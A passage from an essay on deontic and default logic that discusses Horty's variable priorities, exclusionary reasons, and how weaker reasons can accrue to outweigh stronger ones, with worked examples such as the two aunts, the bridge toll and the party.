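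The only proper scenario contains d₁, d₃ and d₅, so Nixon is a pacifist. Every proper scenario must include d₅ because nothing opposes it. This default makes d₃ stronger than d₄, and d₃ in turn makes d₁ stronger than d₂. A scenario with d₂, d₄ and d₅ is not proper, because d₃ is still triggered and defeats d₄. This works only if the test for defeat takes account of the facts, because d₂ < d₁ and d₁ < d₂ are incompatible only given the added facts about rankings.

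Each candidate scenario determines a ranking by ordinary logic, and the test then uses that ranking without changing it. A scenario can therefore be tested without first establishing which scenario is proper, so the method is not circular, even though the ranking helps to select the scenario that supports it.

A source also cannot settle a conflict in its own favor by claiming to be more reliable. Suppose one witness says "the light was red, and I am more reliable than the other witness", while the other says only that it was not red. Relying on the first witness gives a stable scenario in which she ranks higher. Relying on the second gives another stable scenario, because nothing in it supports the first witness's claim about the ranking. There are still two extensions, just as there would be if the first witness had said only that the light was red.

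Mark Schroeder's "weight recursion", from *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), ranks reasons differently from Horty's theory. One set of reasons outweighs another if the reasons for giving more weight to the first outweigh the reasons for giving more weight to the second. Each comparison is settled by another one level up, until one side has no reasons left. In the extended Nixon case, this gives the same answer as Horty's theory, because there is a reason to prefer the friend's opinion to the journalist's and none to prefer the journalist's. Horty instead settles all the levels together, and he also allows some rankings simply to be facts.

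### Ignoring a reason

Some information weakens a reason without removing it. If Eric says that a distant animal is a bird and Susan says it isn't, learning that Eric has poor eyesight may lead us to believe Susan. A variable priority theory can represent his poor eyesight as a reason for ranking his statement below Susan's. But learning that Eric cannot tell birds from other objects at all undercuts his statement, in Pollock's term, and we should ignore it even if nobody contradicts him.

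Horty thinks the same thing happens in practical reasoning. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a man named Colin who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy a good education, but it is expensive, and choosing it might undermine Colin's support for public education. Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests. Raz argued that this promise is a second-order reason to exclude some of Colin's ordinary reasons, rather than another reason for or against the school.

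To represent exclusion, Horty adds statements of the form Out(d), which mean that default d is excluded. A default is triggered only if its premise holds and the scenario does not imply that the default is out. In a simplified version of Colin's case, one default supports the school because of the education it offers, and another opposes it because of the harm to public education. A third default, based on Colin's promise, excludes the second because the second does not concern his son's welfare. In the only proper scenario, Colin sends his son to the school.

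An excluded default isn't triggered, so its premise is no longer a reason in Horty's sense, whereas the premise of a defeated default still is. For example, if the Colonel tells O'Reilly to ignore the Major's order, rather than giving a contrary order about the gate, the Major's order can no longer defeat the Captain's, and O'Reilly ought to peel potatoes. A reason for excluding a default can itself be excluded. A drug that makes everything look red removes a reason to believe that a red-looking object is red, but an antidote restores that reason.

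Several philosophers, including Schroeder and Jonathan Dancy, have treated excluding a reason as the extreme case of weakening it, and Horty himself once developed a theory in which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. He now objects that this would also exclude every weaker default. That is right in some cases, since if a mathematician is too unreliable to trust, so is a less reliable colleague who contradicts her. But when the Colonel tells O'Reilly to ignore the Major, he doesn't cancel the orders of every Captain. Horty therefore keeps exclusion separate from priority, and only in cases where it fits does he add the principle that excluding a default excludes all weaker ones. The officers example seems to me to refute the threshold view as a general theory.

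### Is exclusion the same as undercutting?

N. P. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, denies that exclusion is simply undercutting in practical reasoning. He does not discuss Horty, but his argument applies to Nair and Horty, who offer this claim as an interpretation of Raz. For Adams, the two differ in what the defeating fact is about. If something rotten gets into a hamburger, this undercuts its tastiness as a reason to eat it, because the burger is no longer tasty. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is still tasty, but its taste is not relevant to the kind of choice Kelly is making. Similarly, a court ignores a faked confession because it is poor evidence, but may ignore an illegally obtained one because the trial has to be fair.

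An excluded reason can therefore still matter elsewhere. Kelly may regret missing the burger, a companion may eat it because it is tasty, and a confession that a criminal court excludes may be admissible in a civil case. Horty's logic can represent some of this because it excludes particular defaults rather than facts. For example, it can remove the default from the confession to criminal guilt and keep a default from the same confession to civil liability.

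Regret is harder to represent in Horty's logic. Colin may regret the harm to public education, but once the default about that harm is excluded, its premise is not a reason in Horty's sense unless it triggers some other default. Horty could respond by marking excluded defaults as reasons of another kind, without changing which scenarios are proper. Adams shows that undercutting and exclusion have different grounds and that a full account of reasons should distinguish them. However, he gives no example in which treating them alike leads to the wrong conclusion about what to do, and he admits that the distinction depends on how people describe the choice.

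### Two disagreements with Pollock

Nair and Horty report that Pollock's theory handles a case that Horty's does not. Eric says that he himself is unreliable. One default leads from his statement to the conclusion that he is unreliable, and a second leads from his being unreliable to the exclusion of the first. Horty's definitions give these results:

| Defaults relied on | Binding defaults |
|---|---|
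| Neither | First |
| First | Both |
| Both | Second |
| Second | Neither |

No row matches, so there is no proper scenario. Believing Eric gives us grounds to ignore him, and ignoring him removes those grounds. As with the letter to the aunt, a reasoner with no extension has no settled view on unrelated matters either. Pollock's theory has a clear advantage here, though Horty's has the advantage of treating exclusion in belief and in action together and letting people reason about priorities at the same time.

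The theories also disagree about whether a weaker reason can undercut a stronger one. If Rachael is less reliable than Eric, her denial that Tweety is a bird does not defeat his statement that it is. In Pollock's theory, she also cannot undercut his statement by saying that he is unreliable. Pollock argued that a belief unjustified by one standard must also be unjustified by any higher standard. If weaker reasons could undercut stronger ones, Rachael's statement could remove the support for a belief when the standard was low, but a higher standard would disqualify her statement and restore the belief.

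Horty accepts this consequence and cites the different standards of evidence in law. A court that hears a jailhouse informant may learn from him that a good witness is unreliable, while a stricter court refuses to hear him and believes the witness. Thomason's cautious reasoner, who ignored the shaky report about Tweety, is a similar case. Horty's reply seems right to me because a stricter standard also applies to the evidence against a belief.

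Horty still needs to explain why a Captain can't cancel a Colonel's order by telling O'Reilly to ignore it. He tentatively suggests adding to the conclusion of the Colonel's default that this default is not excluded. On his own definitions, this is not enough. In a scenario that relies on the Captain's instruction, the Colonel's default is excluded, so it isn't triggered and cannot defeat anything, and that scenario is also stable. Protecting the Colonel's order requires a separate default, stronger than the Captain's, which says that the order is not excluded. The Captain's instruction does not exclude this separate default, so the separate default can defeat the Captain's.

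### Using these ideas in another logic

Horty's treatment of priorities and exclusion does not depend on his answer to the order puzzle. In *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic*, Dustin Tucker (2018) compared Horty's and Hansen's systems with input/output logic, in which norms are rules that take facts as input and produce obligations as output. He used Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre's version, which adds constraints to handle conflicts. Tucker worked through a range of examples and found that this logic and Hansen's system almost always agree with each other but often disagree with Horty's.

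Tucker then suggests how to reproduce Hansen's system within input/output logic, and how to extend that logic with some of Horty's devices for reasoning about priorities and exclusion. He later posted a version of the paper that corrects a minor error in the published one. His work matters most to readers who find Hansen more convincing about O'Reilly or the pacifist, because they can reject Horty's account of defeat and still allow for reasoning about which reasons are stronger and which to ignore. In 2026, deontic logicians still considered all three approaches prominent in their field.

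## Whether several weaker reasons can outweigh a stronger one

Because Horty's definition of defeat compares defaults one at a time, two weak reasons can never combine to beat a strong one, as they often do in everyday life. Nair and Horty imagine Max, whose distant relative has invited him to a wedding at a difficult time of year. He would stay at home if only one of his two old aunts, Olive and Petunia, were going, but the chance to see both makes up for the inconvenience. Philosophers call the joint force of several reasons for the same act or belief their accrual.

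### Two aunts and an inconvenient trip

In Horty's theory, the facts are that the trip is inconvenient and that both aunts will be there. Max has three defaults:

- d₁: if Olive will be there, go;
- d₂: if Petunia will be there, go;
- d₃: if the trip is inconvenient, stay at home.

The third default, d₃, has priority over each of the other two. The facts trigger all three in every scenario, so d₃ always defeats d₁ and d₂, and nothing defeats d₃. The only proper scenario therefore contains d₃ alone. Since there is just one extension, both of Horty's accounts of ought wrongly imply that Max ought to stay at home.

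Adding a fourth default, d₄, corrects it. This default is "if Olive and Petunia will both be there, go", and it has priority over d₃. Then d₄ defeats d₃, the only proper scenario contains d₄ alone, and Max ought to go. The two original reasons for going contribute nothing to this result, because d₃ still defeats them.

Nair and Horty point out that adding the fourth default still leaves unexplained why d₄ ranks above d₃. The ranking of the first three defaults cannot explain this, because it can be the same whether Max should go or stay at home. For example, if seeing each aunt is worth 3 to Max and avoiding the trip is worth 5, he should go, but if avoiding the trip is worth 10, he should stay at home.

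One option is to treat the reason provided by both aunts as independent of the reasons provided by each. Nair and Horty grant that this is simple, but find it implausible that the prospect of seeing both aunts is unrelated to the prospects of seeing Olive and seeing Petunia. Still, most writers they know of who discuss the question choose this option. Pollock treats compound reasons and their priorities as independent of their parts, and Schroeder assigns weights directly to sets of reasons without relating them to the weights of the members.

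The other option is to build the compound reason out of its parts. This requires a theory of which reasons combine and how strong the result is. In their 2014 draft, Nair and Horty say they know of no successful attempt to do this.

They also concede that accrual is the most powerful argument for thinking of reasons as weights, since it is easy to picture the second aunt tipping a scale. But they doubt that any two reasons can be compared, as any two weights can. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the Second World War who felt that he ought to join the Free French and also that he ought to stay with his mother. His duties to his country and to his family seem too different to rank. Horty's partial ordering can leave them unranked, whereas assigning each reason a single number would make one stronger or the two exactly equal.

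### Adding up strengths

In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, a chapter in the 2016 collection *Weighing Reasons*, Nair starts with the simplest way of building a compound reason from its parts. Each reason has a numerical strength, and if one supports an act to strength *m* and another to strength *n*, together they support it to strength *m* + *n*.

In his example, a bridge with a $25 toll leads to a movie theater and a restaurant. The toll is a reason of strength 25 not to cross. The movie and the restaurant are reasons to cross, with strengths of 20 and 15. Neither is worth the toll by itself, but their combined strength is 35, so it is worth crossing.

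Several weaker reasons for a belief can also outweigh a stronger one. For example, a woman who wants to know the color of a bird's feathers seems to remember from a documentary, and also from a travel guide, that they are white. Her friend seems to remember reading in a textbook that they are black. The friend's memory may be better evidence than either of hers but worse than the two together.

In other cases, the weights of reasons don't simply add up. Nair takes an example from *Reasons as Defaults*, where Horty imagines someone deciding whether to go for an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Henry Prakken, who studies legal argument and artificial intelligence, had published a similar example in 2005. He added that another jogger might enjoy the combination so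 much that it becomes a reason to run.

Horty also gives a medical example, which reappears in the joint chapter. Two symptoms each suggest a different disease, and the same drug treats both diseases, so each symptom is a reason to give the drug. But together the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which the drug is not appropriate.

A compound default fixes the wedding case but not the runner case. Suppose the runner's reason to exercise is weaker than the heat or the rain alone, but stronger than the two together. Adding a weak default against running when it is hot and raining changes nothing, because the separate defaults about heat and rain still defeat the reason to exercise. The combination has to weaken those two defaults. Horty's variable priorities make this possible if the usual ranking is itself a default with exceptions. A stronger default can then rank exercise above both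 heat and rain when it is hot and raining. In the medical case, a default based on both symptoms can exclude the two defaults that favor the drug.

Horty's logic can therefore represent the right verdict in all these cases, but someone has to specify each interaction by hand. The logic doesn't explain why the two aunts strengthen each other as reasons while heat and rain weaken each other.

### The party

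The runner example depends on how a particular person feels about the weather. Nair's second counterexample is about belief, and probability theory supports it. John and Bill dislike each other and rarely appear together, so learning that John will come to a party is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will come. Learning that Bill will come is also a reason to believe this. But learning that both will come proves it false.

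Suppose that, of 100 equally likely cases, John comes alone in 20, Bill comes alone in 20, both come in 1, and neither comes in 59.

| What the person learns | Cases left | Cases in which exactly one comes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| John is coming | 21 | 20 | about 95% |
| Bill is coming | 21 | 20 | about 95% |
| Both are coming | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses, most writers agree that evidence confirms a hypothesis if learning it would raise a rational person's confidence in that hypothesis. John's coming and Bill's coming each confirm that exactly one will come, and together they refute it. Nair thinks it plausible that a fact is a reason to believe a hypothesis if and only if it confirms that hypothesis, but his argument requires only that very strong confirmation provides a reason, and that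 nothing is a reason to believe what it rules out. He can bring the support from each fact as close to the maximum as he likes by stipulating that each man attends rarely enough and that their attendance overlaps little enough.

### Which reasons add up

One could reply to these examples by redescribing each one. The reason not to run, for instance, may be the discomfort of running in the heat rather than the heat itself. Nair does not reject such descriptions, but he wants a general account that also covers belief, not a separate fix for every case. He proposes that reasons add up only when they are independent, and that the independent reasons are the basic reasons of his earlier paper, which do not derive from other reasons.

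In the party example, John's coming is more fundamentally a reason to believe that John will come without Bill. If he does, exactly one of them will come, so his coming is derivatively a reason to believe that too. Bill's coming likewise supports the belief that Bill will come without John. The two facts therefore support "exactly one comes" by supporting two incompatible outcomes. In the 100 cases, learning that John is coming raises the probability that he comes without Bill from 20% to about 95%, but reduces the probability that Bill comes without John from 20% to zero.

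A practical reason for one act can derive from a reason for another when the first act is a means to the second. If someone has promised to meet Mark for lunch downtown and can only get there by train, the reason to take the train derives from the reason to meet Mark. This suggests a new counterexample to simple addition. Suppose the movie and the restaurant's only seating are at the same time. Each is still a reason to cross the bridge, but the two together are no stronger than either alone, because crossing is a means to two ends that exclude each other. But if someone would enjoy a movie and has promised to see it, both reasons bear directly on seeing the movie, and they add up.

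Nair treats the runner the same way. The rain might be a basic reason not to be out in the rain, but neither rain nor heat is a basic reason not to run. The restricted principle therefore does not apply, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

This gives derivative reasons a use they lacked in Nair's explanation of oughts, but it does not show that Horty needs them. A theory that recognized only basic reasons could also say that basic reasons add up, and Nair notes that his proposal works whether or not there are derivative reasons.

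### Where the proposal falls short

Restricting the principle to basic reasons removes the counterexamples, but it also stops the principle from explaining the cases it originally explained. The movie is a basic reason to see the movie, and the restaurant is a basic reason to eat there. Neither is a basic reason to cross the bridge, so the restricted principle no longer explains why crossing is worth $25. The wedding case has the same structure, since going is a means to seeing each aunt.

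A simple theory could avoid this by recognizing only one basic reason, the reason to do what is pleasant. The strength of every other reason would then depend on how much pleasure the act would bring. Nair rejects this theory because it is controversial and because much of the appeal of reasons is that they allow many different things to matter.

He suggests instead that basic reasons for different acts add up if a person can do the acts together. This gives the right answers for both versions of the bridge case and for the wedding case. It works less well when doing one act makes the other harder. For these cases, Nair suggests using the probability of doing the second act given that one does the first. Suppose this means multiplying the weight of the second reason by that probability, and that the probability is 50% in either order. Starting with the movie gives 20 + 7.5 = 27.5, which justifies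 the toll. Starting with the restaurant gives 15 + 10 = 25, which only equals the toll. The order should not matter, so the suggestion needs more work.

Nair also worries that people disagree about which reasons are basic, and that confirmation theory does not settle the disagreement. In the party example, John's coming confirms both "John comes alone" and "exactly one comes" under that theory, but the theory does not specify that the second kind of support derives from the first. Nair hopes to define the difference between basic and derived support in terms of probability, but in 2016 he described this as an open problem.

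Nair considers giving up on explaining accrual and treating it as a brute fact, which is close to the first option in the joint chapter. Critics of W. D. Ross, who held that several basic duties determine what we ought to do, complained that he could not explain how they do so. Nair thinks the same complaint applies here. He also finds it incredible that the strength of the case for crossing the bridge might not depend on the movie and the restaurant.

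A better argument concerns undercutting. Suppose the woman who remembers white feathers learns that the documentary and the guide were about another species. This undercuts both memories and their joint force. Nair finds no case in which something undercuts two reasons but not their accrual, and a theory that treats accrual as a brute fact leaves this pattern unexplained.

The argument is also a reason not to add independent compound defaults to Horty's theory. If a default based on both memories outranks the textbook, excluding the two defaults based on single memories leaves the compound one in place, so the woman would still conclude that the feathers are white. Horty could add a rule that excludes the compound default too, but the need for such a rule suggests that the compound reason was not independent.

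### Probabilities instead of rankings

Nair made more progress in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, an article published in *Ethics* in 2021. He separates two tasks: finding a way to represent the strength of reasons, and explaining why they add up in some cases but not in others. For beliefs, he uses a standard measure of how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H:

strength = log [Pr(E given H) / Pr(E given not-H)]

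The ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis H is true with how likely it is if H is false. The strengths of two pieces of evidence add up exactly if the two are independent given that H is true and also given that H is false.

Suppose the bird's feathers must be either black or white. The friend's memory of the textbook is five times as likely if they are black. If they are white, the memory of the documentary is three times as likely and the memory of the guide is twice as likely. The strengths of the two memories of white feathers are log 3 and log 2. If these memories are independent once the color is fixed, their strengths add up to log 6, which is more than log 5, so together they outweigh the textbook, though neither does so alone. If the guide's author had copied the documentary, the memories would not be independent and this sum would overstate their force.

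The party example fails the same test. Bill comes in half of the 40 cases in which exactly one man comes, but in none of those in which John comes. Each man's attendance is 30 times as likely if exactly one comes as otherwise, so simple addition would give log 900 in favor of "exactly one comes". But if both men come, that is false. So for beliefs, Nair has an answer to the question he and Horty left open, and it does not depend on deciding which reasons are basic.

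Reasons for action are harder to account for because confirmation, which always runs in both directions, cannot simply stand in for them. A promise to help Callie move is a reason to help her, but helping her is not a reason for having made the promise. One solution is Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star's view that a reason for an act is evidence that one ought to do it. The formula then applies with "one ought to do it" as the hypothesis. But Horty and Nair want reasons to explain what people ought to do, and that explanation may fail if facts about reasons depend on prior facts about what people ought to do.

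Itai Sher takes the strengths of reasons for action as given and derives both probabilities and utilities from them. He distinguishes cases where reasons add up from cases where they do not, but he assumes that their strengths are numerical. Nair thinks someone may yet justify this assumption by finding plausible principles about which reasons are stronger, but he has no concrete proposal.

He also discusses other logicians' attempts to add accrual to default logic, which specify when two reasons together are stronger than either alone, but not when they are strong enough to outweigh the toll. He makes a similar criticism of accounts based on his own earlier distinction between basic and derivative reasons. Yet he counts Horty's theory among the best-developed accounts of undercutting and of how one consideration strengthens or weakens another. The numerical theories therefore do best on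 a problem that Horty leaves open, and may not do as well on the problems he set out to solve.

### Overlapping reasons and complete plans

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, no one now defends simple addition. The entry also describes a problem for Nair's restriction to basic reasons. One reason not to shoot Vic is that it would cause him pain, and another is that it would cause him severe pain. Neither reason seems to derive from the other, but adding them would count the same pain twice.

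The philosopher Chris Tucker defends a version of addition that avoids this problem, which he discusses in *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022) and his book *The Weight of Reasons* (2025). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle is that reasons always add up if they are basic, do not overlap, and support maximal options, which are roughly complete plans of action. Anything that changes a reason's weight, as rain changes the weight of heat, must be taken into account before the reasons are added.

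The use of complete plans also solves Nair's problem about the bridge. The movie and the restaurant are not basic reasons for crossing, but both support any plan that includes both of them:

| Plan | What supports it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on this side | Saving the toll | 25 |
| Cross and see the movie | Movie | 20 |
| Cross and eat at the restaurant | Restaurant | 15 |
| Cross and do both | Movie and restaurant | 35 |

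The best plan involves crossing. If the movie and the meal are at the same time, the last plan is impossible and the best plan is to stay. This requires no separate rule about which acts go together, because an impossible combination of acts doesn't count as a plan.

Tucker's principle still requires judgments about which reasons are basic and which overlap. Horty's variable priorities could help show how some considerations change the force of others before reasons are added together, but a ranking of single defaults provides no way to add them.

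Several logicians have since developed systems that consider a whole set of reasons at once. In *Reason based detachment* (2023), Knoks and van der Torre treat weighing as an inference from an issue and a set of reasons to a verdict. Knoks, Shao and colleagues added numerical weights to this framework in *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024). *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (2026), by Yu, Cai and colleagues, formalizes Tucker's theory with weighted reasons. In such systems, two aunts can together outweigh an inconvenient trip without a fourth default, if someone can justify the numbers.
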